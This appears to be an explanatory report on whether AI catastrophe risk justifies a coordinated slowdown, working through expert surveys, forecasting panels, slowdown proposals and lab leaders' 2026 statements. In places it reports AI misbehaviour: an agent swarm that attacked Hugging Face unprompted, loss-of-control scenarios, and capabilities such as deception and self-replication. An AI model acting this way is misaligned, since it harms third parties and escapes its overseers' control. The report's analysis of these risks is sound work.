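# Does the risk of AI catastrophe justify a coordinated slowdown? Building the estimate and weighing expert opinion

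## What has to be estimated before a slowdown can be justified?

A coordinated slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement among leading developers or states to advance AI capabilities more slowly than they otherwise would. Supporters argue that companies are building AI systems faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that this could cause a catastrophe, meaning very large harm from AI. Some opponents doubt the danger. Others accept it but doubt that slowing down would help, and some expect rivals to carry on regardless. The proposal became widely known in 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In September 2026, the heads of several leading laboratories took up the proposal.

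On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, asked companies and governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow the rate at which they improve AI models. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as rivals who soon agreed. The title's premise is a 20% chance of destruction. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

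Whether even a one in ten or one in five chance of AI catastrophe justifies a slowdown depends on which event the person giving the estimate had in mind, by what date and under what policy, and on how much slowing down would change the odds.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

In a loss of control, AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and people can no longer stop or correct them. Amodei points to a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally disobedient but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

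A person can misuse even an obedient AI to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Racing adds to the danger indirectly, because companies and states that fear falling behind cut short the testing that might catch disobedience or the potential for misuse.

A slowdown would reduce some of these risks more than others. Extra time helps against loss of control if researchers use it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It does less to prevent misuse of models already in circulation, and it reduces racing only if the rivals slow down too.

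### What a percentage means for an event that can happen only once

An insurer can say that one house in a thousand burns down each year because it has records of many houses. Nobody has records of many civilizations that built advanced AI. A probability in this debate is therefore a degree of belief: a number for how strongly a person, given what they know, expects one particular event. An urn gives the number some content. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 10% should be as willing to stake a prize on the catastrophe as on drawing a black ball from an urn of 100 balls, ten of them black. (For extinction the bet has to stay imaginary, since no winner could collect.)

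*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put 272 experts through a similar exercise. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's replies in between. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the wording, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm from a named risk between 2025 and 2030. Any point placed on the worst level had to come from a milder one, so experts also had to say how likely they thought the milder outcomes were.

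Two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. This does not contradict his 10%, because a degree of belief can be sincere but poorly grounded. Degrees of belief must still be logically consistent, so nobody can reasonably think the death of all humans is more probable than the death of at least a million.

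### The outcome and the deadline

The outcomes that people call catastrophic differ in size by a factor of more than 100 million. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is at the low end. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that an advanced model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that the harm must arise from a single incident. The Delphi study's threshold was more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion of losses or, as MIT Sloan adds, intangible damage on a comparable scale. A forecasting question about the death of 10% of humanity concerns about 800 million people.

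Extinction (the death of all humans) and disempowerment (a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future) are more severe than any of these. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes either one, and people often give theirs without specifying a date or defining the outcome.

The money thresholds make a large difference to probability estimates. The internet takeover that Amodei fears would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study even if nobody died. A forecaster could sensibly give that event a 30% probability and extinction 1%.

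Press reports conflate these outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* printed two figures of 10% almost side by side, Hinton's for the death of all humans and the Delphi panel's for a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. NDTV also simplified the panel's answer, which gave at least 10% to each of 18 of the 24 risks, not to AI as a whole. The chance of at least one of those 18 occurring would be about 10% if they always occurred together and at least 85% if they were independent.

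Risk estimates with different deadlines are easy to misread. The Business Times' figure of one in five matches the top of Hinton's earlier range, 10 to 20% within 30 years. His newer figure, 10% within ten years, implies a higher risk if the yearly chance is constant, even though it looks lower. It becomes 27% over 30 years, while the earlier range becomes 3.5 to 7% over ten. If he instead expects almost all the danger to fall in the next ten years, the two estimates are consistent.

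The deadline in a risk forecast matters even more when evaluating a slowdown. If a delay moved a catastrophe from 2035 to 2037 without improving safety, a forecaster asked about the risk "by 2036" would report a large improvement. A fair comparison needs a deadline late enough to cover both the fast and slow paths, or a milestone instead of a date, such as the first AI system that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything.

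### The condition

People who forecast the same outcome by the same deadline may still be assuming different actions in the meantime. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he also said it "depends on what we do next". He was urging companies to slow their largest training runs, but he did not say what the chance would be if they did.

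Amodei (2026) raises a related objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose. That is a sound objection to estimating a single probability, but it doesn't apply to estimating two, one with a slowdown and one without.

Experts can supply such pairs. The Delphi panel answered its questions for two scenarios: "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Even in the second scenario, the panel gave a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Neither scenario includes a slowdown, so the difference between the panel's answers can't be used as an estimate of a slowdown's effect.

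### What a slowdown could be

The condition "if developers slow down" is also not yet well defined. MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* quotes the technology critic Ed Zitron, who complained that nobody had given a substantive explanation of the word. More exact proposals do exist, and the fullest set is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

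The bluntest option is a pause, which stops capabilities from advancing for a time. A government could impose one by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none to train new ones. AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap.

A softer rule would change how companies divide their computing power. It might require them to devote at least 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything that came out of the safety share. This would discourage a firm from passing off capability work as safety research, because its competitors could use the published results.

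Other rules limit the pace directly. AI Futures Project suggests that companies doing AI research use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which would slow the loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise to go no faster, unless keeping the promise would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The Institute for Progress proposes a rule that would take effect only once automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Computing power and talent would then move to safety research or to wider use of existing AI.

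Finally, a government could cap the risk itself. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its contribution to existential risk, and the law might limit that contribution to, say, 1% a month. AI Futures Project concedes that this is enormous by aviation standards. The monthly figure is a hazard, meaning the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet, and it accumulates over time. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, independently of one another, their combined risk would reach 40% in about seventeen months.

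Someone who endorses one form of slowdown may not endorse another. Amodei wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and says that pacing does not mean halting training. In his November essay he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. That question separates two doubts that people often combine, about whether a slowdown would do good and whether it can happen.

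### The four quantities behind the decision

The no-slowdown risk is the probability of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and the slowdown risk is the probability of catastrophe with a slowdown. The risk reduction is the first minus the second, in percentage points. AI Futures Project, purely as an example, puts irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% under its risk cap, a reduction of 35 points. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses both numbers in a model and labels them a scenario, not an estimate.

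The estimate has to weigh the reduction in risk against the harm from delay. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a slowdown that delayed those cures would lead to deaths they could have prevented. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest reduction that would outweigh the harm from a slowdown.

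The fourth quantity is the chance that others comply. Donald Trump answered the September appeals with "Whoever wins AI, wins", and China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. If only some slow down, the risk differs from that of a full slowdown and is not quite that of no slowdown. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* illustrates this with invented odds of extinction: 10% if neither of two countries rushes, 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, and 60% if the competitor does.

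A high p(doom) does not by itself justify a slowdown. Someone might put the risk of disaster from present methods at 90% at full pace and 89% after a year's delay. That person has reason to demand different methods or a much longer halt, but little reason to want a one-year delay. A low p(doom) does not rule out a slowdown, either. If delay cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 0.5%, it would prevent about 120 million deaths in expectation, counting only people now alive.

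### Why an unconditional forecast mixes two futures

Most published figures carry no condition, and the forecaster has silently averaged over what governments and companies might do. Let q be the forecaster's probability that a slowdown happens. Their overall probability of catastrophe, P, is then

P = q × slowdown risk + (1 − q) × no-slowdown risk.

P is the average of the risk with a slowdown and the risk without one, weighted by how likely each future is. Two forecasters might both accept the illustrative figures of 75% without a slowdown and 40% with one. If the first thinks a slowdown is unlikely (q = 20%), she reports a P of 68%. If the second thinks it is likely (q = 80%), he reports 47%. Their answers differ only because they disagree about the politics of getting a slowdown.

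The same P can also hide opposite views of the policy. Here are three invented forecasters who all set q at 50%:

| View of delay | No-slowdown risk | Slowdown risk | P | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps | 35% | 5% | 20% | 30 points |
| It changes nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| It backfires | 10% | 30% | 20% | −20 points |

The last row is possible. Carlsmith, who favors building the capacity for restraint, warns that a badly designed slowdown could concentrate power or hand the lead to authoritarian governments. All three forecasters could truthfully report a risk of "one in five", but only the first has given a reason to slow down.

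A low P can also mislead, because it may already assume that a slowdown is likely. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% without a slowdown and 2% with one, and is 90% sure that governments will carry one out. The formula gives a P of 4.8%. If a minister took that as proof of safety and cancelled the slowdown, the risk would rise to 30% by the forecaster's own estimate.

Asking for both conditional risks removes most of this confusion. But governments are most likely to slow AI down after a frightening accident, which would itself be evidence that the systems are dangerous. A forecaster who imagines worlds where slowdowns happen may therefore report a high risk of catastrophe given a slowdown, even while believing that slowing down helps. To inform the decision, the forecaster has to hold the dangers of the technology fixed and estimate how the risk would change if governments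 or companies brought about a slowdown.

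## What do surveys and forecasting panels say about the risk?

Few surveys collect separate estimates of the risk with and without a slowdown. The published estimates range from less than 0.1% to about 50%, largely because the surveys differ in the outcomes they cover and in their respondents.

### The AI Impacts surveys

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the longest-running survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The survey invites people who have published at leading AI venues, which since 2023 have been five conferences and a journal.

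The 2016 edition included a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave probabilities for five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the latter. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% again in 2022 and 2023.

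Later editions also included a direct question about extinction or disempowerment. In 2023, each respondent got one of three versions at random. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The second version covered only the next 100 years and also had a median of 5%. The third covered only disasters that result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%.

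Those medians are inconsistent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could end or disempower humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question. But random assignment should have produced three groups with similar views, so the phrasing alone seems to have moved the median by five points.

AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting the answers. The figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general version of the question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered. Of these,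 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

Respondents' views may have changed only slightly, even though the median doubled in a little over a year. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from one popular answer to the next. Only 51% of the pooled answers were at 10% or above. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean, which depends on every answer, rose by only about two points.

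More of these researchers worried about false information than about catastrophe. Portfolio reports that 83% saw AI helping to spread false information as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Researchers can take a 10% chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

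Most respondents did not favor a slower pace, despite their high risk estimates. Asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Far more respondents, 72%, wanted to see safety research expanded.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

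Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the 2023 result, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If the most worried researcher answered 95% instead, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%. A large gap between the mean and the median therefore suggests that a minority gave very high estimates.

Answers to the fourth edition follow the same pattern. Suppose that the 49% of respondents who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and that those who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 13%. The remaining quarter must then have averaged about 52% to bring the overall mean to 18.2%. The 3% and 13% are invented, but any plausible values leave a sizeable group who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment near 50%, and a larger group who think it unlikely.

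A headline such as "researchers put the risk at 18%" therefore describes the view of almost no individual researcher, and it hides how much they disagree. When one well-informed person says 1% and another says 50%, at least one is badly wrong or is using very different information. Grace accepts this about individuals but notes that their combined judgment could still be good.

### Does the survey exaggerate the risk?

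The main complaint is about non-response. In January 2024 a commenter in an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that only 15% of those invited had taken part in the 2023 edition. If worried researchers were more likely to respond than relaxed ones, the results would overstate the field's concern, a problem known as non-response bias. The commenter calculated that AI Impacts had paid respondents a total of $138,000, and suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 and offering each of them more, perhaps $100, to raise the response rate.

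Grace replies in *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. Another large survey of AI researchers, in 2025, had a 4% response rate. The invitation to Grace's survey described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and questions about extinction did not appear until the third page. Of the people who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the ones about extinction.

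Her best evidence comes from the AI Impacts respondents who said they had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents said the topic had been a particular interest of theirs. Campaigners may well have been more likely to respond, but there were too few of them to have produced the median.

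This leaves the opposite possibility, that sceptics stayed away because they think the survey is foolish or harmful. Grace knows of a few who did. In 2024 the team let people who declined explain why, and two of the twelve who gave a reason objected to the research or its likely consequences. She suggests that such people might make up about a tenth of those who didn't respond, though she doubts it is that many.

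For every 100 researchers invited in 2023, 15 answered and 85 didn't. Suppose a tenth of those 85 are determined sceptics who would have answered 0%, and the rest think like the respondents. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which Grace reports was still 5%. For the median to be zero, about three in five of the missing researchers would have had to answer 0%, or somewhat fewer after counting the respondents who answered 0%.

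The 5% median is therefore fairly robust. The mean is less so because it depends on the size of the very worried minority, which a modest difference in response rates would change. The fourth edition also had a lower response rate than the third, and Grace's checks on who took part come from 2023.

Some biases could lower the figures. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher median risks. Women were also less likely to respond, but they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. Portfolio adds that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to build its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, although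 expecting AI to become very powerful could make someone either more or less afraid of it.

Another objection is that people who write "5%" may mean "very unlikely" and would choose a far smaller number if the format encouraged it. A 2023 study found some evidence for this. Researchers told one group that the chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000, then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The group's answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question. Grace replies that somebody who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also knows of no other study that has found the effect. Still, an effect that large is a reason to distrust small percentages from people who seldom work with them.

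### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, puts new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every few months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments.

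The panel considered a narrower outcome than extinction or disempowerment: a disaster, directly caused by AI, that killed more than a tenth of the people alive when it began within five years. Forecasters gave separate answers for different scenarios of progress by 2030, including a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

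If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of this catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold.

Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting before that happened.

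The eight-point gap for 2100 may differ from the benefit of a slowdown, because the slow scenario doesn't specify why progress is slow. The technology may have disappointed, in which case nobody has to hold back systems they know how to build. A slowdown would also have side effects that the forecasters had no reason to consider, such as the loss of a lead to a less careful rival.

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same scale from any cause, including war and disease. Their median estimate was 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute calculated the share of this risk that each person attributed to AI, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some forecasters gave AI a large share because they expect it to play a part in almost any future disaster. Others thought the older dangers were substantial on their own.

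Estimates were far higher for a much smaller disaster. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters think there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. They most often expected it to arise from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack, and next most often from military systems.

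Three other forecasts bear on how governments might respond and what else could go wrong:

- The median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.
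- With rapid progress, experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.
- Experts expected Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow. The 2025 figure was nearly $21 billion.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covered a shorter period, late 2025 to late 2030, than LEAP's mass-death question and set a lower threshold for catastrophe. The organizers invited 826 experts, of whom 272 took part and 163 completed the study. If nobody adds new safeguards, the panel's highest mean probability of catastrophe is 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyber-offence and the ability to spread copies of themselves. Under the same assumption, the mean is 16.6% for competitive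 dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the first figure. This range reflects how much the average might have differed with another sample of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true risk probably lies within the range.

The study's threshold also treats deaths, financial losses and intangible harms as equivalent. Its organizers acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. A reader can't tell which kind of harm an expert had in mind.

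The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks. Because of this overlap, the researchers warn in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) against combining the 24 probabilities into one overall figure.

### Safety specialists and small polls

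In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median estimate was 25%, well above the medians in any of the AI Impacts surveys. These leaders know the arguments better than most machine-learning researchers do, but many of them chose their careers because they already thought the risk was high, so their estimate can't represent the opinion of the field as a whole.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. "Plausible" has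 no fixed numerical meaning, so it could describe a 5% chance or a 50% one.

Nearly four in ten of these researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping. If both articles describe the same poll, more than a tenth of its respondents wanted development to stop.

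That doesn't show that researchers have turned toward a slowdown since 2024, when 34% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred a slower pace. Even with a random sample, a result of 40% from 103 people has a margin of error of nearly ten points. The margin can reach 14 points for a poll of 50, the size of the one the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet held among Nordic researchers the same autumn. The questions also differed, and a person might feel most optimistic about a slower world without wanting governments to bring it about.

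| Survey | Who answered, and when | Outcome and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third edition | 2,778 researchers, 2023; 15% responded | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, fourth edition | 1,580 researchers, December 2024; 10% responded | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI experts, May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
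| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI experts, May to June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025; 826 invited | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities, by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Cybernews, from Playtech | 103 researchers, October 2026 | Self-improving AI a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% "very plausible" |

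### Why the answers differ

The choice of respondents can change the result more than anything else. The organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the general AI Impacts question, with an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" progress. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Published researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023. The added wording and the more than two years between the surveys probably contributed to the difference, but a gap of around 45 points is hard to explain without self-selection, since the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk.

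Wording affects forecasts even when the respondents and the subject stay the same. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098 instead. Occupations are largely made up of tasks, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year difference. If wording can shift a forecast by decades, the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk deserves little weight.

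Some surveys contradict each other even after allowing for the obvious differences between them. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 for all kinds of AI-driven events combined. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance by late 2030 of an event caused by dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

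Several features of the Delphi study could account for this. It counted intangible harms, which LEAP's question left out, and it reported means, which a few very worried experts can pull upward. Its panelists specialize in AI risk. They also had to divide their points among five levels of harm, which may encourage people to assign some points to every level. Nobody has run the two methods on the same group of experts, so it is unclear how much each feature contributes.

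Agreement between surveys can be just as misleading. The fourth AI Impacts survey and LEAP's rapid scenario both have a median of 10%. The AI Impacts respondents were estimating the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control, at any time and at whatever pace of AI progress they expected. LEAP's experts were estimating the chance of mass death by 2100 if AI has already overtaken people by 2030. Only the first survey would count a takeover that killed no one, while a disaster that killed a billion people but left the survivors in charge would count only in the second. Grace concedes she doesn't know how much of her respondents' probability is for literal extinction, but she suspects the share is low.

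## What are public warnings and denials by prominent people worth as evidence?

Unlike survey respondents, who anonymously answer questions written by someone else, public figures choose their own words and timing, and many have money or a reputation at stake. To use one of their statements as evidence, a reader needs to know exactly what the speaker claimed and how likely they were to say it even if it were false.

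### What a signature commits its signer to

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter that made the idea of a pause widely known. Its signers wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Musk was among the backers, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). He announced his own AI company within four months of the letter.

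In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Vermeer, 2025, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*).

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signers included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

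About 1,300 employees of the leading Western AI companies, including chief scientists at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they gave no probability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the full text in *Import AI 467*.

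Amodei signed both the extinction sentence and the July letter, neither of which called for a pause. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He still opposes a pause, which is consistent with having signed both documents.

People with very different probabilities can also sign the same text. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could endorse the 2023 sentence, but so could someone who puts it at 0.1%, because even that chance amounts to eight million expected deaths. A person might support a ban on superintelligence out of fear for jobs, or from religious conviction, without expecting a catastrophe. The number of signatures therefore measures support for a proposal, but is very weak evidence of how likely the signers think a disaster is.

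### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models at the two companies. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints most of his thread. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

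Coxon's "could" is consistent with a probability of 1% or 50%. He was clearer about which systems he feared. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they aren't smart enough to outwit people on that scale. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

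In much of his thread, Coxon reported what his colleagues believe, which they could confirm or deny. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it the same day and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models is low, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter whose newspaper had covered the resignation, said on TPT, a US public television station, that people at the company might have distanced themselves from Coxon instead.

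Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their leaders had agreed to rather different things:

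- Altman agreed with the need to pace development and promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, explains that under Amodei's plan such evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman later added that pacing does not mean stopping.
- Hassabis said the essay pointed the right way but that the details needed work. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* notes that in July he had proposed an industry body to test models before release, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.
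- Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he endorsed no specific policy.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to act safely on its own. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology.

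Of the three endorsements, only Altman's included a promise that outsiders can check. Musk's required the least of him. His company would have to slow down if every company did, but he promised nothing in the meantime.

### The numbers that named people have given

Few of these people attached a number to their warning. The table lists estimates from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), along with Turner's estimate, Hinton's answer to the BBC and two statements relevant to the same outcomes.

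| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, on CNN | August 2026 | P(doom), undefined | None given | None given | 10–20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, to the BBC | 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given | Over 10% |
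| Alex Turner | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | "Depends on what we do next" | One in three |
| Elon Musk | Not given | P(doom), undefined | None given | None given | About 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, safety researcher | Not given | P(doom), undefined | None given | None given | 99.99% |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Permanent loss of control | None given | Superintelligence built without better alignment | He "expects" it |
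| Yann LeCun | Not given | P(doom), undefined | None given | None given | "A lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust |
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | "The end of the world" | 2030 | None given | 0% |

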